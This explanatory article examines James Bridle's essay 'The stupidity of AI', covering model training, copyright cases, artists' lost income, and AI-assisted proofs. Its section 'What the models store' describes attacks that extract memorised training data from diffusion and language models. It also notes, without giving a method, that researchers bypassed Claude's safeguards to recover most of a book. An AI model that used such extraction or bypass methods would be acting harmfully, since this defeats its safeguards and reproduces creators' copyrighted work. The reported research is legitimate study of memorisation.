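# James Bridle's "The stupidity of AI" and its critique of generative AI

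## Bridle's ideas about AI and the essay of March 2023

"The stupidity of AI" is an essay by the British writer and artist James Bridle, published in the Guardian on 16 March 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT three and a half months earlier, and programs such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion could already turn a typed phrase into a picture. These are all examples of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other media after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Bridle argued that companies had built this software by appropriating existing culture wholesale, and that it was dangerous to believe that it was intelligent. This account of the essay is based on passages quoted by other writers, the short summary that accompanies the audio version, and what Bridle has written and said elsewhere, not on the full text.

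### From a degree in AI to "Ways of Being"

Bridle, who uses they/them pronouns, took a master's at University College London that combined computing with cognitive science and wrote their 2004 dissertation on creative uses of AI, according to their own biography. In a June 2023 talk for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Bridle described their interest in AI since then as vague and "somewhat cynical", and said they cared less about the technical details of technology than about its social and political effects.

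Bridle's book *New Dark Age* (2018) was about living among technical systems too large and complex for any one person to understand. Bridle told Vaughan-Lee, in *An Ecological Technology*, that this can be frightening because it leaves people with less power to act. In the book, Bridle also attacks the assumption that computers make the world clearer and help to solve any problem. In an interview from the start of 2023, Green Dreamer's *‘Artificial’ intelligence and lies of a computerizable world*, Bridle gave online shopping as an example of how this assumption goes wrong. The engineering that makes a purchase feel effortless also hides the badly paid workers, the hot data centres and the exhaust of the delivery trucks. Bridle said that convenience hides "usually people who are worse off". They make a similar complaint about generative AI, which produces a picture in seconds and hides the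 illustrators whose work made it possible.

*Ways of Being* (2022) is about what Bridle calls more-than-human intelligence, meaning intelligence that animals, plants and ecosystems have as well as people. (The American ecologist and philosopher David Abram coined the phrase "more-than-human".) Bridle's favourite illustration is an experiment with gibbons. Researchers put food outside an ape's enclosure and left a stick on the floor to see whether the animal would use it to reach the food. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans did. For decades gibbons showed no interest, and so looked less intelligent than their relatives. Then somebody hung the sticks from the top of the enclosure, and the gibbons immediately grabbed them and hooked the food. Gibbons live in trees, so they attend to what is above them, and their long fingers are bad at picking things off the ground. Bridle concludes that intelligence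 depends on the kind of body a creature has, and that it arises in relationships between a creature and its surroundings, so a test of what goes on inside one head misses most of it.

Bridle's answers on whether machines can be intelligent are hard to reconcile. They told Vaughan-Lee that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, is plainly unlike human thinking but does do "intelligence things" in narrow domains. They told Evans (2023) that AI can only ever be a subset of human intelligence, because humans set and direct its few points of contact with the world. They told Green Dreamer that existing AI was not intelligence at all, just very powerful computers. Something radically unlike human intelligence can hardly be a subset of it. Bridle's more consistent view is that intelligence comes from engagement with the world, so a machine with more and wider contact with the world might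 be more intelligent. Bridle therefore never held that a machine cannot be intelligent, though a reader who knows only the title of the Guardian essay could easily think so.

### Corporations as artificial intelligence

When people at conferences asked when "real" AI would arrive, Bridle often answered that it was already here, in the form of corporations. The answer usually got an uncertain laugh. *Rethinking intelligence*, an excerpt from the introduction to *Ways of Being*, explains the comparison. In the popular imagination, an AI has clear goals, sensors to read the world and effectors to act on it, something that works like pleasure and pain, the resources to carry out its will, and enough legal and social standing that others look after its needs. Bridle argues that a large company fits the same description. Growth and profit attract it, while lawsuits and falls in shareholder value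 repel it. The law treats it as a person for many purposes and protects its speech. Bridle also cites the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who likened corporations to hive organisms whose workers come and go but put the collective's goals above their own while they are part of it.

This definition is loose, since it would also cover an army or a well-run university, and few people would call either one artificial intelligence. But Bridle does not rely on it much as a definition. They told Green Dreamer that the comparison was partly meant to deflate the whole notion of AI.

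The part of Bridle's argument that matters for the 2023 essay is that AI takes after the companies that build most of it. Bridle uses "corporate AI" for AI built by large companies and shaped by their aims, and described it to Vaughan-Lee as combative, acquisitive and always seeking to increase its own power. Bridle told Green Dreamer that an AI raised in the hothouse of a capitalist corporation will see the world as that corporation does. Bridle was careful to call this a metaphor, but there is an ordinary mechanism behind it. A company decides what to build, which data to collect, what counts as success in training and whom to sell to, so its aims can show in the product even if the machine has nothing like a greedy character.

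*Ways of Being* gives an example of this near its start. Repsol, a Spanish oil company, used AI to look for places to drill in Epirus, a remote region of Greece. Bridle returned to the case in *AI is doing exactly what its creators want it to do* (2024), an interview with the newspaper El Mundo, where they called AI as it now exists a business technology that corporations developed for capitalist ends. Bridle's objection does not depend on the software being stupid. It may have been excellent at finding oil, which would make the objection stronger.

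Bridle uses the same idea to explain why some people who build AI also warn that it could destroy humanity. In Bridle's view, rich and powerful people can imagine another intelligence only as something that dominates, because that is how they behave, and they fear it will do to them what they have done to everyone else. This may be decent psychology, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, which depends on what the machines can do and whether anyone can control them.

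Bridle still thought machine learning could be put to good use. In May 2022 they published a short post on their own site, *The AI and the Tree*, which begins with a list of bad uses of AI: beating people at games, using up the planet's resources more efficiently, and confusing images with art. It then sketches a good one, an AI that plans projects for a human carpenter. The user would enter the dimensions of their surplus or recycled wood and a rough sketch of what they wanted to build. The program would evolve a design, match it to the available pieces and produce full building instructions.

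Bridle hoped the program would produce odd designs, based on a non-human understanding of grain, knots and loads, with shapes chosen for strength that no person would think of. They also wanted it to allow for the inaccuracy of hand tools, whereas most digital fabrication aims for machine precision. "What we need from machines is things we're not very good at," Bridle wrote, naming planning, optimisation and novel strategy. They imagined the AI as a colleague in the workshop. (Bridle later returned to AI-assisted carpentry in a piece called *AI Chair 1.0*.) Ten months before the essay, Bridle had already described their complaint about images and art and a fairly concrete idea of what they wanted instead.

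### How image generators and chatbots work

Much of the essay's argument turns on what these programs do with existing work, so the mechanics matter.

An image generator starts from pictures paired with captions, billions of them, which the developers or their suppliers gather from the web. This is its training data, the material from which a model learns. Stable Diffusion and the 2022 version of DALL-E both use a technique called diffusion. The developers take a training picture and add random noise to it, a little or a lot, up to the point where only static remains. They then train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, to estimate the noise, given the spoiled picture and its caption. In the commonest version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

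$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption, $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the developers really added, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it. After an enormous number of small corrections the estimates become good. To make a new picture, the program begins with pure static and removes the estimated noise a step at a time, with the user's phrase in place of the caption. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed form of the image, to save computing power.)

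The program keeps only the training pictures' effect on its parameters, so it does not look up pictures and paste pieces of them together. Each picture's effect is usually spread thinly across the parameters. When it isn't, most often because the same picture appears many times in the data, the model can produce a near copy. Storing training material closely enough to reproduce it is called memorisation.

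ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The developers cut a vast body of text into short pieces called tokens, roughly words or parts of words. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

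which gets smaller as the model gives higher probability to the token $w_i$ that the author really wrote. A model fresh from this stage will continue any text but is a poor conversationalist. So in a further stage people write model answers and rank competing ones, and the developers use the examples and rankings to push the model towards the kind of reply that people prefer. When someone types a question, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is done.

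That formula does not include truth. A true sentence is often the likeliest continuation because people write many true things, but where the training data are thin, a fluent false sentence can score just as well. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The ChatGPT of March 2023 could not search the web to check its answers. Later systems can, and their makers also train them on problems whose answers a computer can verify, so Bridle's complaint about truth applies most directly to the ChatGPT of that time.

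In both formulas, success means matching something a person has already made, so without the pictures and text there is nothing to train on. Whether the people who made them are owed anything is a separate question, and Bridle's view in the essay was that they are.

### The essay's four claims

Bridle makes four claims. Companies have enclosed common culture by using it as training data. Their products exploit the people who made that culture. The companies and their admirers misrepresent chatbots as intelligent, which is dangerous. And corporations have captured the technology and made it worse.

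Enclosure means turning land or goods held in common into private property, as happened to English farmland. Trinity College Dublin's *We are in a digital version of the enclosures*, from 2026, describes the old arrangement as unequal but negotiated, one in which commoners had recognised rights, lords owed them duties, and local courts enforced both. Enclosure ended the commoners' rights. Around the time of the essay, in the Green Dreamer interview, Bridle recommended *Imperial Mud*, James Boyce's history of the enclosure of the English Fens between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, and said that the British had tried out at home what they would later do across an empire. Applied to culture, the idea is that writing and pictures that anyone could see, learn from and add to have become the raw material of a private product.

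Before Bridle, Mansell (2021) had already applied the word "enclosure" to AI art in *Enclosing or democratising the AI artwork world*. The term has since spread, and *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) suggests that the present moment in AI may be the start of a new enclosure movement. An article from Loyola University Chicago summarizes the modern version of the idea: "The inputs are collective; the infrastructure is private."

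An obvious weakness of the analogy is that data, unlike land, can be copied, which an article in the Big Issue concedes even while defending the digital commons. A villager shut out of a field has lost it, but an illustrator whose drawings were used to train Stable Diffusion still has them, and the public can still look at them. Much of the material was never common property, since its makers held copyright in it. Stable Diffusion is also an open-weight model, meaning that its learned parameters are published so that others can run it on their own machines, so the comparison with enclosed land fits it poorly. The analogy still holds for rights and returns. Contributors had no say in the use of their work, and a company that keeps its model to itself decides who may use the result and at what price.

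The claim about exploitation concerns particular people. A generator can compete with the illustrators and writers it depends on, who for the most part neither agreed to this nor received payment. The summary attached to Bridle's essay in its podcast form uses the phrase "wholesale appropriation of existing culture". It helps to keep this apart from a charge that critics often make alongside it. As Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reports, many of them see the output of generative models as no more than randomised plagiarism, remix or collage. That is a claim about what comes out, and for most pictures, given how diffusion works, it is a poor description. Exploitation is about what went in and who profits, and it could hold even if no generator ever reproduced a single drawing. (Courts have since had to rule on both the copying that goes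 in and the copies that come out.)

In the fullest passage on intelligence, quoted on social media by the digital ethics writer Axbom, Bridle writes that believing this kind of AI to be "actually knowledgeable or meaningful is actively dangerous". Technology companies propose to serve ChatGPT's replies to people searching for information online, and some commentators want it in classrooms as a teaching aid. If both happen, Bridle argues, its hallucinations will enter the permanent record and come between readers and sources they could test, until nobody can tell the hallucinations from the sources. Bridle adds that people need their own critical judgement more than ever because technology companies have already damaged the ways in which information spreads.

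Bridle makes two separate claims in that passage, that a chatbot knows and means nothing, and that relying on it will spoil the common stock of knowledge. The danger in the second claim comes from how often the chatbot is wrong and how seldom anyone checks, so one can worry about it without settling what knowledge or meaning is. The second claim is also an empirical forecast, and the outcome could change as error rates and habits do. Bridle's closing phrase, about "the dreams of badly programmed machines", is inaccurate as a description of the engineering, because no one programs the replies and training makes them both fluent and unreliable.

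The claim about capture appears in a passage that the literary scholar Alan Jacobs quoted on his blog. Bridle writes that the lesson of the current wave of AI is that "intelligence is a poor thing when it is imagined by corporations". Bridle argues that if profit is the highest virtue and shareholder value the measure of everything, artistic, imaginative and emotional expression will be impoverished. This applies the argument about corporate AI from *Ways of Being* to images and writing, where it is weaker than it was for oil in Epirus. Profit-seeking companies have paid for plenty of good films and novels, so the passage needs more support for its claim that the owners' motives impoverish the work. The simpler claim that a few companies decide what the technology is for does not depend on that reasoning.

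### Which claims depend on which

The claims about enclosure and exploitation both assume that the models could not exist without other people's work, and the way the models are built supports this. But one claim can hold without the other. A company that trained only on books long out of copyright would exploit no living author, yet it could still use a common inheritance to build a product it alone controlled. If it instead licensed every picture and paid every illustrator a fair price, both complaints would be much weaker, though the company would have just as much control over the technology.

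The essay's claim that AI is stupid is largely separate from its case about culture and labour, which could hold even if that claim were false. A model could be very capable and still rest on unpaid work. If anything, capability makes the exploitation worse, because clients are more likely to replace illustrators with a generator that works well. An illustrator who loses a client this way has no less of a grievance if the machine is brilliant.

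Capture is more loosely tied to Bridle's other criticisms. Bridle uses it to explain why the machines are poor thinkers and poor artists, an explanation that would be unnecessary if they turned out to be good ones. But it also supports the argument about danger, since chatbot errors spread widely only if many people use chatbots, and in 2023 large companies proposed to bring chatbots to many people through search. Concentrated control is also the only one of Bridle's worries that grows as the machines improve, because a powerful technology in a few hands matters a good deal more than a stupid one.

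## Training data, artists' work and the courts since 2023

Stable Diffusion is a good test of Bridle's charges of enclosure and exploitation because its developers named the source of their training pictures, and the German non-profit that assembled the collection, LAION, published its method.

### From web pages to Stable Diffusion

LAION built its dataset from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that an American non-profit collects. LAION's software searched the pages for pictures with "alt text", the short description that a site owner adds for blind readers and search engines. It downloaded each picture and passed it, with its text, to CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. LAION threw away the pairs that scored poorly, about nine in ten of some 50 billion. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that 5.85 billion pairs remained, 2.32 billion of them in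 English. LAION released the captions and the pictures' web addresses but not the pictures, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download the images from the original sites.

Academics in Munich and engineers at the start-up Runway trained Stable Diffusion with computing power from Stability AI. They used small versions of the English-captioned pictures first, then larger ones, and finally a subset that another program, trained on human ratings, had picked out as attractive. That last stage favoured pictures made with care. Nobody asked the photographers and illustrators for permission or paid them.

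A site owner could keep Common Crawl out with robots.txt, a file of instructions for programs that crawl the web. But an illustrator whose drawings were on a gallery site or in a client's online shop had no control over that file, and few people who posted a drawing in 2015 could have guessed that it might be used to train an image generator. In December 2022, four months after releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI said it would exclude pictures from the training data for a later version if their makers had registered an objection.

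The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for copying one of his pictures. He lost in September 2024 and again in a higher court in December 2025. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, a law firm's commentary on a later case, building a dataset like LAION's can fall under the legal exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Bridle was therefore right about the facts for Stable Diffusion, though German courts have found LAION's part in it lawful.

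### What the models store

Shortly before Bridle wrote, researchers had begun to test whether models also keep copies of the pictures they are trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Each image starts from different random static, so the 500 should differ. Where many were almost identical, the researchers suspected a stored picture and compared them with the original. They found 94 near-exact copies by an automatic measure and 109 by eye, roughly one for every 3,200 captions. Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least a hundred times in the training data.

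They also ran a more controlled test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that they trained 16 models, each on a random half of the collection, generated about 1.05 million images and compared them with the training set. They recovered 1,280 training images, or 2.6 percent. The models trained repeatedly on a small collection, so the rate doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion.

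Removing duplicates from training data only partly prevents copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4 with an attack that needed far less computation. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, in which most of the image matches the original and one part varies. These appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. All such counts are minimums. *Cyclic Denoising* points out that the earlier attacks relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or filtering on a huge scale, so they could easily have missed copies that nobody knew to look for.

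Language models can store far longer works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but little of most other books tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed and colleagues, January 2026) tested commercial chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96 percent of the same book nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77 percent without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4 percent. This memorisation probably has the same cause as the repeated pictures, since famous books are copied and quoted many times across the web.

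Models hold more than statistical patterns for some works, although AI companies often respond that patterns are all they hold. The companies are probably right about an ordinary illustrator's drawing that appeared once or twice among billions of images, so that illustrator's complaint has to be about the training itself and the competition that follows.

### The American rulings

US courts judge this complaint under fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. When considering purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

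In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on training AI models with books. In one of the cases, Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use, and that Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. To avoid a trial over the library, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. But the sum is a benchmark for piracy, because on Alsup's reasoning a company that buys one copy of each book and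 scans it owes their authors nothing more.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but only because the authors had offered almost no evidence that Meta's model harmed their sales. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood a market with competing works even if it reproduces none of them. This theory, known as market dilution, is close to Bridle's charge of exploitation. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings depend on the facts each side presented.

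On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, in a case about a legal search engine. Ross Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross and based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. Ross had argued that its users never saw a headnote. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that this argument failed because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so passing them through a model gave them no new purpose. Ross also did not need the headnotes, since it had some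 ten million judicial opinions that it could have used for free.

The court emphasized that Ross's program returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new. How far its reasoning extends is therefore in dispute, even among groups that represent authors and copyright owners. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for a group of copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group that speaks for authors, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. An image generator that sells illustrations to an illustrator's clients looks a lot like Ross, but its makers can reply that it produces new pictures.

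Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found the law still unsettled on 5 November. Sarah Andersen and two other illustrators sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the gallery site DeviantArt in January 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims proceed in August 2024. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that a car photography company has since accused Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures.

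### Munich, London and Luxembourg

European courts have examined more closely what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, used simple prompts to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs, and ChatGPT produced them, sometimes word for word. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court concluded that the lyrics were physically present in the model, which made the model a copy. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court found that the data-mining exception covered gathering the texts and converting them for analysis, but not the training that followed. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose its revenue from the lyrics and to pay damages. OpenAI has appealed.

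The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno admitted that it had taken the songs from YouTube, which meant bypassing the site's download protection. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail and still counts as a copy. They then applied American fair use law and found that it did not protect Suno. Bristows notes that they distinguished Bartz and Kadrey because Suno's output closely resembled the originals and could replace them. They also ordered Suno to stop copying the works for training inside the United States. Suno can still appeal.

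Getty Images did much worse against Stability AI in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any training had happened in Britain. That left its argument that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that Stable Diffusion's parameters did not store Getty's photographs. That description of the model is hard to accept for the hundred or so pictures that Carlini and colleagues recovered, but nobody has shown the same for Getty's collection as a whole. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains.

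The European Union's Court of Justice may settle much of this for its member states. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google because the Gemini chatbot answers questions by retrieving and summarising news articles. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, gave the court a non-binding opinion on 3 November. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but discussed them anyway. In Szpunar's view, training involves copying, but applying the data-mining exception to it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners. This position is much friendlier to AI companies than the Munich rulings. Szpunar was more critical of Gemini's answers, and Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*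 (2026) led with the warning that using articles to answer queries may infringe copyright.

### Lost work and income

Economists have found some of the evidence of market harm that Chhabria wanted. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, compared Upwork freelancers whose work AI could do with freelancers in less exposed trades, before and after the new tools appeared. Writers and editors lost about 2 percent of their monthly jobs and 5 percent of their earnings after ChatGPT's release. People who made images lost about 4 percent of their monthly jobs and 9 percent of their earnings after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released. A strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that job advertisements for image work fell 17 percent relative to those for manual work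 after the image generators arrived.

These comparisons can separate the effect of AI from a general slump in freelancing, but they cover only short jobs on online platforms and early versions of the tools. They are therefore a poor guide to the income of a book illustrator with regular publishers. The Society of Authors surveyed its British members in January 2024. About a quarter of the illustrators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37 percent said their income had fallen in value because of it. Fewer than 800 of some 12,000 members replied, and those who had lost work had more reason to do so. The true shares may well be lower, but the harm is real and falls on the people Bridle had in mind.

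### Would stronger copyright pay artists?

In *Copyright Won't Solve Creators' Generative AI Problem* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that illustrators would not gain if training on a picture required a licence. Most artists, Doctorow says, sell through a handful of publishers, labels and studios, which can require them to sign over any new right in their contracts. Doctorow writes that giving such an artist more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money. The companies would collect the licence fees and could then use the models to replace the artists. Doctorow prefers collective bargaining, and Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the studios' use of AI by striking in 2023.

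Events in the music business have since given Doctorow's argument some support. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025 and licensed its recordings, and Universal made a deal with another generator, Udio. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued both labels, alleging that they had neither paid nor informed the musicians who played on the recordings. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator largely on its own stock library and called this approach ethical. Some contributors complained that they had agreed to the library's terms years before anyone mentioned AI.

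News publishers may not be strong enough to bargain either. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can.

But Doctorow's argument is against rights that artists can sign away individually, and licensing can be collective instead. A collecting society negotiates for thousands of songwriters and pays them their share directly. A week before the Suno ruling, GEMA launched a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files for companies that build AI music tools. Illustrators could do something similar, though each would probably receive little, since a model trained on billions of images depends very little on any single drawing. A licence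 also would not restore lost commissions, which matter far more to most illustrators than any likely fee.

### The enclosure analogy

Bridle had the English fens in mind. Five months before the essay, Bridle's post *The Great Levelling* (2022) described how investors and nobles drained the wetlands in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and drove tens of thousands of commoners off the land. When commoners filled in the ditches, the authorities punished whole villages. Bridle insists that the economic loss cannot be separated from the loss of a culture and a landscape.

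An illustrator whose work is used for training still has the drawing, so the comparison with enclosure depends on a loss of rights. But commoners lost a shared right to use land, while an illustrator who objects to training is defending a private right to exclude others. The legal scholar James Boyle argued in 2003 that expanding copyright and patents was itself a second enclosure movement, and on that view a new right to forbid training would enclose more of the culture. Bridle's charges of exploitation and enclosure therefore call for opposite remedies, since protecting artists means giving them control or payment, which conflicts with keeping a commons open.

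Defenders of the enclosure analogy can reply that generators compete with the people whose work they copied. The income studies support this reply, but it is an argument about exploitation, not enclosure. Weavers who lost their work to power looms also had a grievance, though no one had enclosed anything.

The analogy best fits what websites have done since. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 sites whose text developers commonly use for training. In a single year, sites closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Counting terms of service as well, 45 percent of C4 carried restrictions. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began to block AI crawlers by default for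 new customers and to offer site owners a way to charge them for access. These barriers also block researchers and archivists, who had not appropriated anyone's work.

*Big Tech is Like the Enclosure Movement* (2026) says the enclosure of the web began with social platforms, which drew people away from open tools such as email and hyperlinks and then charged for access to the audience. AI allowed the platforms to sell users' posts as training data too. In February 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google train on posts its users had written for one another without pay, in return for a reported $60 million a year to Reddit. It later restricted access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages.

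## Whether chatbots are intelligent, from 2023 to 2026

The title of James Bridle's essay "The stupidity of AI" could mean that chatbots can't solve hard problems, that they have no contact with the physical world, that they aren't conscious, or that people shouldn't rely on them for facts. One of these claims can be true without the others. A pocket calculator is reliable but has no experiences, and many clever people get their facts wrong. The essay's passage on intelligence mostly warns against relying on chatbots for facts.

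### A chair made from scrap wood

A year after the essay, Bridle used the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT in *AI Chair 1.0* (2024) to try an idea they had already imagined, an AI that would plan projects for a carpenter. They listed the wood left over on their balcony: four pine panels 18 millimetres thick, a sheet of 4-millimetre plywood, an L-shaped piece of chipboard, a plank, a long dowel and five square beams, each about a metre long. They had a saw, a drill, screws and glue, and they asked for step-by-step instructions for a chair that used as little wood as possible.

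ChatGPT's plan was conventional. The seat was a 480 by 400 millimetre piece of the plywood, and the front legs were lengths of beam. The rear legs extended above the seat to hold a pine panel as the backrest. Planks under the seat added support, and pieces of dowel braced the legs. Bridle followed the plan as literally as they could, but had to decide where the screws went and doubted the dimensions enough to check which way round the seat should be. ChatGPT also made pictures of the chair, but they didn't match its instructions. When Bridle pushed for a stranger design, ChatGPT produced one that they couldn't build and that wasn't very interesting.

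The finished chair holds a person, but the seat creaks and gives. Bridle would have chosen thicker wood and considered gluing on a second layer from the leftover plywood. The chair is also taller and deeper than most, which suited Bridle, who is six feet tall. Bridle concluded that the designer "has read a lot about chairs, but has never sat in one", and that it had still done a pretty good job.

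This is literally true of ChatGPT, but the thin seat is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Bridle had asked for as little wood as possible, so thin plywood was a reasonable choice. An engineer who had never sat down could also have spotted the problem, because a panel's stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness, and a second layer, properly glued, would make the seat about eight times as stiff. Bridle also didn't give the same list to a human carpenter for comparison.

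The mismatched pictures may have more to do with how OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to DALL-E 3, the separate program that handled its picture requests at that time. Otherwise they look like better evidence, since a designer with one particular chair in mind would hardly draw a different one.

Bridle discussed the chair again in an interview with the Japanese art magazine Bijutsu-Techo. In the English transcript, *More-Than-Human Aesthetics* (Bridle, 2024), Bridle said the result was less interesting than they had hoped, because they had wanted combinations of wood that would never have occurred to them. They also said that the AI had learned nothing from the experience, while their own carpentry had improved slightly. They called this "commensalism" and defined it as a relationship in which both sides get better. Biologists call that mutualism. In commensalism, one side benefits and the other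 is unaffected, which fits Bridle's account of working with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT never found out that the seat creaked, which supports Bridle's view that intelligence comes from engagement with the world. But the set-up was partly at fault, because Bridle could have reported the creak and asked for a revised plan, as a client would with a human designer who worked by post. Bridle was right that the ChatGPT of 2024 lacked contact with the physical world, but the chair doesn't show how much that matters.

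### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Pure mathematics requires much less contact with the world, and AI systems have become very good at it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians hadn't known whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning reach an infinite speed at some point.

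Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes how OpenAI found the answer. The company ran about 10,000 AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, for 88 hours. A hundred of them began with the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out viscosity. After about 50 hours the agents had found blowups in them, which persuaded OpenAI that the harder problem could be solved. The solution is a vortex that, given a smooth push from outside, spirals ever tighter as it stretches and thins. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million.

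The outside push caused some argument. Howlett (2026) wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside push.

On the same day, as Kai Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, as a statement about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It is equivalent to a statement about prime numbers:

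$$\left|\,\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\,\right| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, the integral is the standard estimate of that number, and $C$ is a constant. So the number of primes is never far from the estimate.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Code that long could prove something subtly different from the hypothesis without anyone noticing. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they ruled this out. They put the accepted statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers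 have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

These results show that such systems can solve hard problems. A step that sounded right but was false, the kind of error Bridle feared from ChatGPT, would have failed the checks.

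People did contribute a good deal. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes drew on smooth forcing, a technique that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. But human mathematicians also build on each other's methods, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it.

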